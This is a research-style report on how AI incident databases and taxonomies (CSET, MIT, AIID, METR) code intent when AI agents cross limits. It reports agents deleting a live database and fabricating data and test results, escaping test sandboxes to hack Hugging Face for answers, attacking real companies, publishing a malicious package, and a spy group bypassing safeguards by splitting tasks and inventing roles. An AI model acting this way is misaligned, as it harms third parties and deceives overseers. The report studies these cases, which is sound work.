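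Comparisons between editions need care because the classifier may have recoded some of the older incidents. If the edition with about 1,200 incidents instead contained the older 988 with their codes unchanged, close to nine in ten of the added incidents must have been coded as intentional. That is possible, but only about six in ten of the added incidents belonged to the malicious-actors domain.

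The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model then in use and announces plans for another recoding, which will cover all reports and use a different model and revised instructions. This could considerably change the number of "AI, intentional" incidents even if no new incidents are added.

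## What do the CSET taxonomies and the database's own fields ask about intent?

The two CSET taxonomies are clearer than the MIT one about whose intention counts, because their definitions refer to the people who build or run a system. Neither therefore has an intent code for an agent that knowingly breaks a rule. Coders can record some of what the agent did in other fields, such as autonomy and type of failure.

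### CSETv0 and expected behaviour

The first taxonomy, CSETv0, has a field called "probable level of intent". According to the AI Incident Database, coders choose "deliberate or expected" if it is at least very probable that the system acted more or less as "at least one of the people or entities responsible for it" expected. They choose "accident" if the harm very probably arose because the system acted in an unexpected way, and "unclear" if the evidence is too thin or contradictory to support either. Of the 100 incidents with CSETv0 codes, 72 are accidents, 24 are unclear and 4 are deliberate or expected.

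Neither definition depends on whether anyone wanted the harm. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Starbucks used to match staff to predicted customer numbers. It favoured cost savings and gave workers constantly changing shifts, often at short notice. She thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause them hardship. But if Starbucks expected schedules like these, the CSETv0 code should still be "deliberate or expected".

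On that reading, the code covers any system that worked as planned but still hurt someone, so 4 incidents out of 100 is surprisingly few. Two explanations fit the totals. The early incidents may have been mostly malfunctions, or coders may have paid more attention to the word "deliberate" than to the definition and used the code only when somebody meant harm.

Only the expectations of responsible parties count, so the hotel deletion is an accident even though the agent expected it. CSETv0 lists these parties in a separate field and defines them as those with operational control over the system or over the people who had that control. The five most common entries are all companies: Google, Amazon, Tesla, Facebook and Apple.

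Under this rule, a coder could enter "accident" for a planned attack. Someone who tricks a company's chatbot into leaking customer data has no operational control over it in the ordinary sense, and the leak surprises everyone responsible for the chatbot.

### CSETv1 and design intent

CSETv1 has a narrower field about design intent, meaning the intent of the people who built or deployed the system. The question on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If the answer is yes, coders also indicate whether the reported harm was the expected one or a different one.

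This wording implies at least three answers: the system was not meant for harm, it was meant for harm and caused the expected harm, or it was meant for harm but caused some other harm. The page doesn't list the permitted values or explain what coders should enter when they can't tell. The AI Incident Database displays CSETv1 charts for autonomy, sector and several other fields, but none for intent, so getting a figure to compare with CSETv0's 4 in 100 would mean counting the individual annotations.

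The question and its explanation also differ slightly. The question covers systems "developed or deployed" for harm, but the explanation refers only to systems "designed to do harm". If a scammer uses an ordinary voice-cloning product to impersonate someone's daughter, the answer to the question is yes, because the scammer deployed it to deceive. The explanation suggests the answer is no, because the developer designed the product for something else. Since scams are so common in the AIID, a count of "yes" answers would depend heavily on which reading the coders followed.

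In both readings the intention belongs to a person. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* explains its entry for "intentional harm caused by an AI system" by noting that someone can design a system to harm others, although the phrase alone might seem to include the system's own intentions. It describes unintentional harm as including harm that the developers did not envision.

A coding agent that deletes live reservations would get a "no", because its developer built it to write software and the hotel company used it for that. The follow-up about unexpected harm applies only to systems meant to do harm, and even for those it wouldn't distinguish disobedience from error. An armed drone that attacks a building after its operator has ordered it to hold fire would get the same answer as one that misses its target and hits the building, because both were built for harm and caused harm that nobody expected.

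Because the definition changed from expectation to purpose, the two CSET fields also don't form a single series. The Starbucks software would probably be "deliberate or expected" in CSETv0 and "no" in CSETv1. A researcher who combined the fields to see whether intentional harm was rising would partly be measuring the change in definition.

### Fields that describe what the system did

The autonomy fields come closer to describing an agent's conduct. CSETv0 codes autonomy as high for 31 incidents, medium for 36, low for 14 and unclear for 10. CSETv1 has much the same three levels but numbers them. An Autonomy1 system operates without simultaneous human oversight, an Autonomy2 system has a human overseer who must be able to override it in real time, and an Autonomy3 system only advises a person.

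The hotel agent would be coded Autonomy1, assuming that no employee was watching as it worked. An agent that deleted old records overnight on its owner's instructions would get the same code, because Autonomy measures how closely people supervised the system, not whether it followed instructions.

CSETv1 has only one autonomy field, and its chart describes how autonomously the technology operated when the incident occurred. A second field, for the level of autonomy the system was set up to have, would help. Suppose a company requires its agent to wait for approval before each command, and the agent goes ahead without it. The company set the agent up to work at Autonomy3, but it was operating at Autonomy1 at the time of the incident. Recording both levels would show that the agent exceeded its permissions, though not whether it knew.

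CSETv0 also has a field for "causative factors within AI system", where coders can choose more than one type of failure. The most common, "specification" (45 incidents), applies when a system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or someone in a similar position. "Robustness" (35) covers systems that became unsafe because of their environment or inputs, and "assurance" (16) covers systems that people could not adequately monitor or control. Another 22 incidents are coded as unknown or unclear.

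Of all the CSET codes, "specification" best fits a disobedient agent, but it also covers an agent that follows instructions too literally, because the standard is what people truly intended. In the hotel case, the agent deleted live records that the company didn't want touched. If the company had written "remove every record that blocks the update" and forgotten that some of those records were live, an obedient agent would have caused the same deletion and received the same code.

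"Assurance" might also apply to the hotel case, because nobody stopped the agent from using the password it found. Entering both codes would record more about the incident than either code alone. It still wouldn't identify a knowing violation, since an agent that mistook the live database for the test copy could get the same two codes.

CSETv1 has a field for whether coders can directly and clearly link the technology to the adverse outcome. A "yes" means that the technology's behaviour was linked to the harm and that the harm might not have happened if the technology had acted differently. The framework behind the taxonomy, by Hoffmann and Frase, is stricter. It requires that the harm *would not* have happened without the AI's behaviour, and it isn't enough for the AI to be part of a larger system that caused harm.

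The hotel deletion passes both tests. An agent that carries out a harmful order also passes them, because the harm would not have happened if it had refused. The field links the harm to the system's actions but does not record the instructions it was given.

Two other parts of CSETv1 could help coders describe incidents involving agents. It has separate fields for tests by developers and tests by users, in controlled or operational conditions, so a coder can record that an agent misbehaved during its developer's safety test. These fields are more precise than the MIT timing field, but their definitions don't cover a test that begins on an isolated computer and causes damage elsewhere. CSETv1 also has free-text notes where coders can explain their answers. A coder could write there that the agent had restated a ban before breaking it, but a researcher would have to read the notes to find such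 cases.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann developed a different classification from CSET's work on the AIID. She first looked for recurring patterns in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. Because CSET hadn't chosen those at random, she then checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200. Her six mechanisms differ mainly in who, if anyone, means to cause harm:

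| Mechanism | Who means to cause harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and generally the user too | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | The user or operator | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Users talk a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | Nobody | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
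| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Staff accept a flawed voice-matching system's accusations of cheating in English tests |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Scheduling software gives Starbucks workers erratic hours |

AI failure was the most common mechanism, linked to 89 incidents in the random sample. More than one mechanism can contribute to an incident, so the counts total more than 200. Hoffmann found that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, which broadly matches the MIT classifier's codes.

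In another 48 incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample, she could not tell harm by design from misuse. Both labels imply a harmful purpose, but it was unclear whether the developer shared the user's. Outsiders often can't tell because they don't know which model was involved. It was therefore hard to say whose intent was behind the harm, even though all the candidates were human.

An agent acting on its own fits best under AI failure, though imperfectly. Hoffmann defines this mechanism as a system making an error, malfunctioning, degrading in performance or producing biased output, and adds that the behaviour generally surprises the developer, deployer and user. The hotel company was surprised, but the delete command did exactly what the agent had planned, so "error" fits only if it means that the agent should have obeyed.

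Other mechanisms would apply if the case were different. If the agent proposes the command and an employee approves it without noticing that it targets live data, the mechanism is a failure of human oversight. If an outsider plants text that causes the agent to ignore the ban, it is an attack. Integration harm is less plausible, because Hoffmann reserves it for systems that function as intended in an unsuitable setting.

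Hoffmann divides intentional from unintentional harm to help identify which actors an intervention should target. A disobedient agent is a difficult case by that standard. Her suggested measures for AI failures include better accuracy and testing, which suit a face-recognition system that confuses two people. These measures would help with the hotel agent only if the tests checked whether it obeyed restrictions when obeying made its task harder. The company would also want to keep the password away from the agent, which is closer to how Hoffmann treats security. She suggests that future work could represent intentionality in more detail, but her spectrum covers only people.

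The five versions of the hotel case in the first section show what these schemes can distinguish. On a plain reading of the definitions, the codes would be:

| Version of the case | CSETv0 intent | CSETv1 design intent | Hoffmann's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restated the ban and broke it | Accident | No | AI failure |
| The company never mentioned production | Accident | No | AI failure |
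| The agent mistook the live database for the test copy | Accident | No | AI failure |
| A resentful employee ordered the deletion | Deliberate or expected | Yes if "deployed" counts, otherwise no | Misuse |
| The agent proposed the command and an employee ran it | Deliberate or expected | No | Failure of human oversight |

The codes change when a person does something different, but they are the same in the first three rows, where people's aims are the same and the agent knowingly broke a ban, never received one, or didn't realize that one applied.

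In the last row, the employee who ran the command expected it to delete the records, although nobody wanted to strand the guests. That expectation is enough for CSETv0's "deliberate or expected" category, assuming that the employee counts as responsible for the agent. CSETv0 therefore puts an ill-judged approval in the same category as sabotage, while CSETv1 can separate them because its coding depends on purpose.

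### The end of CSET's annotation

Hoffmann and Frase date the first CSET taxonomy to 2021. CSET developed and applied the second between June 2022 and June 2024, according to the introductory file in that taxonomy's online repository (CSET, 2023, later updated). CSET annotated "nearly 300" incidents and has since discontinued the work.

That total is higher than Hoffmann's figure of more than 200 for the same work. The published sector chart supports the lower figure. Its entries for all AIID incidents add up to 268, but coders could enter several sectors for one incident, so the chart probably covers fewer than 268 incidents. Some annotations may never have been published, although CSET doesn't give this as the reason for the difference.

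By either count, CSETv1 covers less than a fifth of the incidents that the AIID had numbered by July 2026. More importantly for disobedient agents, CSET stopped coding incidents in mid-2024. Hoffmann's random sample is more recent, but she published it as a distribution of mechanisms and did not continue the CSETv1 intent field. If a later agent incident has no CSET intent code, that shows only that the project had ended.

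### The database's own fields

The AIID has its own fields for every incident, separate from the taxonomies that outside groups contribute. Atherton and McGregor define the four main ones as follows:

| Field | What editors enter | Likely entry for the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the AI technology | The company that made the agent |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system | The hotel company |
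| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Whoever or whatever suffered the adverse effect, or nearly did | Hotel guests, and probably the company |
| Implicated systems | The products, models or wider systems involved | The named agent, with the classes "AI agent systems" and "AI coding assistants" |

None of these fields records intent. The definition of a deployer includes the word "intentionally", but it refers to using the system. The hotel company intentionally used its agent but did not intend the deletion. The deployer field can include an employer, a school or an attacker. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm whether it is accidental, negligent or malicious, so a case can enter the database without anyone deciding which it was.

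Some AIID entries indirectly show a person's purpose. Editors can tag unnamed deployers by role, and "scammers" is one of the permitted roles, so a search for that tag would find many cases of deliberate harm. There is no equivalent for an AI agent, because editors normally list products and models under "implicated systems" and reserve the developer and deployer fields for people and organisations. The MIT taxonomy, by contrast, allows a coder to name an AI system as the main cause.

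The tag "AI agent systems" is still the most useful place to start looking for disobedient agents. Editors should apply it when a system carried out several consequential steps using tools, permissions or delegated authority, not just because a product is marketed as an "agent". They should also describe the authority the system exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages. In the hotel case, this description would include the deletion but not necessarily the ban.

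A search for the tag could also miss older cases. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide expanded the standard vocabulary for agents and coding assistants, but editors who revise an old incident for some other reason don't have to research its missing system tags. A rise in tagged agent incidents could therefore come partly from better tagging.

The same guide describes misuse, failure and security as three ways of looking at an incident, and editors don't have to choose one. A failure includes a system executing something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", which fits the hotel deletion well. The security category includes systems that someone has given unsafe authority, so the hotel case might also fit there because the password was accessible. However, the guide's fuller description of a security incident involves an attacker, and the hotel case has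 none.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

Besides CSETv1 and the MIT taxonomy, the AI Incident Database currently lists a third taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). It covers what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure occurred. Its developers expected coders to know the goal in nearly every case and the technology in many, but thought identifying the technical failure would take expert analysis.

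None of the three GMF fields records intent. The "goals" field covers the system's function, which for the hotel agent would be something like writing or maintaining software. GMF has no separate field for a goal that a system adopts partway through a task, such as the agent's plan to remove the conflicting records. The failure field could hold a technical explanation of why the agent disregarded the ban, if an expert knew about the ban and could find an explanation.

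## Which codes do real incidents of disobedient agents receive?

The hotel case is easy to analyse because its record is complete. Coders of real incidents have only company statements, news stories and whatever part of an agent's output somebody chose to publish. Five well-documented incidents show how the schemes apply to such partial records. In four of them, an agent crossed a limit or attacked a target nobody had meant it to. The fifth, an espionage campaign, is included for contrast because the agent mostly did what people told it to do.

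The AIID displays MIT codes for one of the five incidents, a Replit coding agent's deletion of a database. All the other codes below are *derived* by applying the published definitions to the public record. A classifier might choose different codes, and the tracker on the MIT AI Risk Repository website may have coded some of these incidents differently.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) described as a protective measure against any change to live systems. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Incident 1152*, the agent had also been told repeatedly not to make changes. It deleted the live database anyway, including the data of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then fabricated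 data and test results, and wrongly claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed, which delayed the recovery. The AIID lists SaaStr, Lemkin, the database's users and other Replit developers as the harmed parties.

The instruction was clearly available to the agent, but the evidence that the agent registered it is much weaker because it comes from after the event. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands, and a Tom's Hardware article filed as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5577* quotes it as admitting "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent made these admissions to an angry user after the database was gone, so they don't show what it had taken into account when it ran the commands. The repeated instructions make a knowing violation more likely than if the ban had appeared once in a long file, but on these accounts the right entry is "undetermined".

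The fake data is ambiguous in the same way. A model that fills an empty table with plausible users may be hiding a loss or trying to get the software running again. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the fabrication to a wish to cover up the error. The AIID's description mentions the fabrication but gives no motive, in keeping with its editors' rules.

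The classifier coded the Replit deletion as "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness". That last subdomain is an odd choice for an agent whose main fault was doing something it had been told not to do. The MIT subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals includes systems that act against their users' goals, and its definition mentions deception, so a coder could have defended choosing it at least as well. The previous totals did not show whether the 253 incidents of lack of capability included disobedient agents, but the Replit deletion is an example of one that received that code.

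The AIID page displays these codes without the classifier's stored justification, so readers can't check whose expectation the classifier used when it chose "unintentional". The machine-classified set includes this July 2025 incident, so it extends a few months past the classifier's launch that April.

### The post to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. In one case, the model had instructions to post only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed a conflicting instruction in the benchmark it was working on and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other failures, and built new evaluations from them before restoring limited access.

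The AIID appears to have no entry for this case. That would be consistent with its rules, since a post in the wrong place counts as a harm or near miss only if it reveals something sensitive or disrupts somebody's project. The case is therefore missing from every taxonomy's totals, and its codes in the table below are those it would receive if an editor had accepted it.

The case is still useful because the two instructions conflicted, so the agent had to break one to follow the other. People resolve such conflicts by asking who has authority, and a restriction from the person who assigned the work normally outranks a benchmark's submission rules. The post would be a knowing violation if the model's earlier messages show that it had noticed the Slack restriction and understood that it applied. Following the benchmark's rules isn't enough to prove this, because an agent that had lost track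 of the restriction would have posted in the same place.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied the test's solutions from the company's database. OpenAI had set up the test in what it called a highly isolated environment, with network access only for installing software packages. OpenAI later said that it had trained several research models that spring, including one that went on to drive the intrusion. In many of the training environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents found ways to get both.

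These limits were technical, and an agent learns less from a blocked connection than from an instruction in words, because the block could be a rule, a fault or part of the exercise. But an agent has to work on a barrier to get past it, so there is better evidence here than in the Replit case that the agents had detected the limit before crossing it. Their actions alone don't establish whether they treated it as a prohibition. The test consisted of defeating security measures, and an agent could easily have treated the test's own limits as one more measure to defeat.

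In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 1604 had no codes from any taxonomy. The entry lists Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed, but omits a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. The agents also compromised that customer's account, according to a Reuters story filed under the same incident number.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the real company

Incident 1627 also began as a hacking test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran it with an outside firm, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the chat application of a fictional company and find a user's name. It spent most of the session attacking the intended target without success, then discovered a real company with almost the same name. It could reach that company's website because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The model attacked the real company in four runs.

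Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely for its follow-up assessment in September 2026, the model went further than this, downloading every user's email address, reading private chat histories and deleting a user account. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) does not mention the deletion, although the database's editors later added the September assessment to the entry. Like the Hugging Face entry, it had no taxonomy codes in late November.

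Nobody had forbidden the attack. The prompt did not list which systems were in scope, and it falsely stated that the model had no internet access. The model recognised in its reasoning that the website was real and that the people in the database were "real app users". But it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name. Anthropic's researchers paused the record at various points and asked the model whether the company was real and whether the model had authorisation. It answered yes to the first question 89% of the time and to the second 75% of the time.

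The AIID's description mentions that the model kept attacking after recognising that the target was probably real, but leaves out the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. A coder who read only the description would have good reason to think that Opus 4.7 knew it was doing something forbidden.

The four runs may not warrant the same code. According to Anthropic's July account, the model recognised the system as real in all four, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere, the account attributes this assumption to every run in which the model carried on. If two of the runs contain no such reasoning, they are harder to excuse as a mistake about permission, but they can't be distinguished from the other two when the whole incident gets a single intent code.

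### GTG-1002, an agent under direction

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 technology, financial, chemical and government organisations, and several of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that the agent carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* explains that people chose the targets and oversaw the decisions to escalate.

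Anthropic's safeguards are supposed to stop Claude from helping with attacks like these. According to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, the spies got round them by splitting the work into small tasks and inventing roles for the agent to play. The public accounts contain no sign that the agent recognised a prohibition and overrode it. It was highly autonomous and did great harm, but it was working for its operators.

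### The codes side by side

In the table, "system" means the coder applies the MIT definition to the agent's goal and expectations, and "people" means the coder applies it to the developer's or user's.

| Incident | MIT entity | MIT intent | CSETv0 intent | CSETv1 design intent | Knowing violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | AI (published) | Unintentional (published) | Accident (derived) | No (derived) | Undetermined |
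| Post to GitHub | AI (derived) | System: intentional; people: unintentional (derived) | Accident (derived) | No (derived) | Yes, if it had registered the Slack restriction |
| Hugging Face break-in | AI (derived) | System: intentional; people: unintentional (derived) | Accident (derived) | No (derived) | Likely for the network limits, if the agents understood them as limits |
| Opus 4.7 | AI (derived) | System: intentional; people: unintentional (derived) | Accident, but disputable (derived) | No (derived) | No, on the evidence of the run studied most closely |
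| GTG-1002 | Human (derived) | Intentional (derived) | Deliberate or expected (derived) | Yes if "deployed" counts, otherwise no (derived) | No sign of one |

The first four incidents have identical codes apart from the MIT intent code, even though they include a likely violation, a mistake about permission and a case with too little evidence to tell which it was. The codes separate GTG-1002 from the rest because people directed that agent towards harm.

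The Hugging Face and Opus 4.7 incidents both fit CSETv1's field "producer test in controlled conditions", which the AI Incident Database describes as less likely to expose people or organisations to harm. The database lists an isolated computer system as an example of a controlled environment. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their test systems were isolated, so a coder has to decide whether "controlled" refers to the intended conditions or the actual ones. Lemkin's trial of Replit fits better under the field "user test in operational conditions", which the database describes as carrying a heightened risk.

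### Why one act receives opposite codes

OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems to get test solutions, so a coder who applies the MIT definition to the system's goal enters "AI, intentional". A coder who applies it to the developer's goal enters "AI, unintentional", because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill inside a sealed environment and did not expect an intrusion. CSETv0 counts only the expectations of responsible people, which makes the intrusion an accident. CSETv1 coders would answer "no", because OpenAI had neither developed nor deployed the models to break into another company.

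Four coders could agree on all the facts and still enter those four values. Both CSET codes describe OpenAI, but a reader who thought "accident" described what the models did would wrongly conclude that the models got into Hugging Face by chance.

One entry in the OECD's monitor contains a similar tension. The summary of *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes models that hacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test, but the entry's explanation of why this counts as an incident calls the event a malfunction. Unlike a malfunction, cheating requires a purpose, so the two labels are compatible only if "cheat" describes what the models were doing and "malfunction" describes how far this departed from what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's technical report also calls the models' actions unintended, which is accurate as a description of OpenAI's intent.

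The "accident" code is less certain than it appears in the table. CSETv0 allows "deliberate or expected" if just one responsible person or entity expected the behaviour. A New York Times report filed under the Hugging Face entry describes two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives about security months earlier. Those warnings may not be enough, because worrying that something might happen is weaker than expecting it, and the party the codebook treats as "responsible" for a system is usually a company. But if a later investigation found that a manager had predicted this kind of escape and let the tests continue, the code could change to "deliberate or expected" even though the models' behaviour was the same.

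For Opus 4.7, the code depends on how Anthropic explains the incident. In July, the company thought it was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people want. The model hacked as instructed, but the network unexpectedly led to the outside world. On that account, the system acted more or less as its operators expected, and the harm came from the misconfigured environment. Neither CSETv0 definition fits this well, because "accident" requires the system itself to have acted unexpectedly.

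By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' own conduct was at fault. It described two problems across the incidents: recklessness, and biased reasoning about evidence that the internet was real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The incident itself had not changed since July, but the revised account makes "accident" a much better fit, because Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

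Intent is also hard to code in the Replit case because the incident includes several acts but can have only one code. The agent may or may not have expected its commands to destroy live data. The AIID links the case to one from the same month in which Google's Gemini command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands, and something similar could have happened at Replit. It is harder to see how the agent could have produced thousands of fake users without expecting to, so "unintentional" is a defensible code for the deletion but a doubtful one for the fabrication.

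Even the coding of GTG-1002 could change. The table codes the entity as "human" because the MIT definition of that code includes improper use of AI systems. But according to the summary on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, the AI "independently performed" a series of steps from reconnaissance to data theft. A classifier that gave those words more weight would code the entity as "AI", and then the intent as "intentional", because the spies wanted the data. The Hugging Face break-in receives the same codes when the coder considers the system's goal. A search for "AI, intentional" would then return an agent that did what its users wanted alongside agents that broke out of their test.

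### Mistaken belief or knowing violation?

A mistaken belief matters only if it affected what the agent did. Anthropic's researchers tested this by editing the incident records and rerunning the models from the same point. With the Opus 4.7 record unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record for the website's domain, which indicated a business several years old, left the rate at about 67%. Adding instead a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. An explicit note from the operator that access was prohibited reduced the rate to zero.

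This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 was acting on a belief about permission. More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already knew that, but signs that it lacked permission did make a difference. The incident therefore resembles the version of the hotel case in which the agent mistakes the live database for the test copy. But the mistake was careless. The model's reasoning raised the issue of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs, and when the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover a real company's live system. A coder needs to record this recklessness, but none of the intent fields provides a way to do so.

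Claude Mythos 5, the model in incident 1628, is harder to classify because it seems to have held a mistaken belief that may not explain its action. During another of these tests, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of installable code. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In re-runs, the researchers strengthened the evidence of a real system just before the model committed to the plan. The share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%.

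The belief that nothing was real seems to have influenced Mythos 5 much less than the belief about permission influenced Opus 4.7. It did have some effect, because the model never uploaded the package by its original route when the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The behaviour comes close to what criminal lawyers call wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding an inconvenient fact. "Mistaken belief" would be too generous a code, but "knowing violation" would be too strong, because the model had concluded that the rule it had stated did not apply. An honest coder would enter "undetermined" and explain why in the notes.

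Another experiment came closer to a knowing violation than the incident itself. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope and that it must not interact with any others. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. In the other 60%, the model carried on even though its working text contained an explicit ban. Those re-runs meet the full definition only if the model's output shows that it had registered the ban. Even so, they make it hard to assume that an agent that breaks an earlier instruction never received it. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and with the research model in incident 1629.

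An incident's code describes a single run, which may not reflect how the model usually behaves. That research model, for example, attacked a real company's application, recognised the company as real and stopped. A coder would reasonably record a mistaken belief that ended when the agent learned the truth. But when the researchers re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If one of the other runs had been the real one, the database would instead describe an agent that attacked a company after seeing the same evidence.

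In these experiments, the researchers' edits could not perfectly reproduce the original environments, and other language models graded many of the results. Few incidents will be studied this closely. Nobody has published comparable re-runs of the Replit agent, so what it would have done after a clearer warning is still unknown.

### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

OpenAI's technical report calls its models' actions a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. The term is reasonable if it means that the models had no grudge against Hugging Face. In the stricter sense, though, a by-product is a result that the agent's plan did not need, and the intrusion was a step towards the solutions, just as the hotel agent's deletion was a step towards finishing the update.

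The PyPI incident includes both. Mythos 5 published the package to target the fictional company in its exercise, but the package also ran on 15 computers at other organisations. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms scanning new packages for malware. The model had not chosen these computers, and its plan would have worked equally well without those installations. "Unintentional" is a fair code for them even if the coder considers only the system's goal.

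One of the scanners then leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to access that firm's live database. This made the firm a target, although the model apparently still treated it as part of the exercise. A coder who judges intent by the system's goal would have to code the installation as "unintentional" and the database access as "intentional", though both affected the same company and share an incident number.

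## What do catalogues made for agent incidents record instead?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, scores agent incidents on two scales instead of giving them a single intent code. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. *Deception* is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 incidents as of June 2026. METR compiled it for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

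Both scales describe the agent's conduct, whereas the CSET fields depend on what people expected or wanted. METR's definition of overreach requires the agent to act knowingly, so an agent that enters the wrong database by mistake has not overreached, however much damage it does.

### Overreach and deception

In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), examples of overreach include breaking out of an isolated test environment, bypassing safeguards and using resources the agent was not meant to have. Examples of deception include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing a method because it is less likely to get the agent caught.

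The hotel agent clearly overreached, because it used a password it had found to enter a database that it had marked as off limits in its own plan. It is harder to tell whether the agent was deceptive. It reported the task as complete without mentioning the lost reservations, which could be concealment or just a short report. With two scales, a coder can be confident about the overreach and leave the question of deception open.

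Overreach is broader than a knowing violation because METR judges it by what the user intended, whether or not anyone stated it. Suppose an agent borrows a colleague's login to finish a job and writes that the user would probably object. The agent has knowingly exceeded its scope, but if no instruction or limit covered the login, it has not committed a knowing violation.

METR sorts each score into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets round routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard the same feat would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. The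 full rubric and the scores for each incident are in an appendix to the risk report.

These tiers measure severity, not the strength of the evidence about what the agent knew. An agent that restated a ban and then broke it with one simple command could rank well below one that escaped from a test environment by ingenious means, even if the first agent's knowledge was much better documented. Opus 4.7 is also a slightly awkward choice of grader, since seven of the incidents come from its own system card (a developer's published report on a new model).

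According to METR, 25 of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

### What 25 out of 44 can and can't show

METR included an incident only if the agent's actions were clearly against the user's intention. All 44 cases are deliberate because METR excluded any that weren't, so the catalogue can't show how often agents break rules on purpose rather than by mistake.

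The figure of 25 is also hard to generalise from. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, in which it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the most interesting ones after a quick review. An agent that hides what it did is more interesting, so the catalogue may overstate how often overreach and deception occur together.

Of the rest, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that publishes more incidents supplies more entries, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave most. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. METR adds cases as it finds them, but its *Featured Research* page listed no second Frontier Risk Report in late August 2026.

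Calculating an incident rate requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for a set of hacking tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute tested seven models in a total of 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. It also includes any honest mistakes about the scope.

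### 698 incidents from public transcripts

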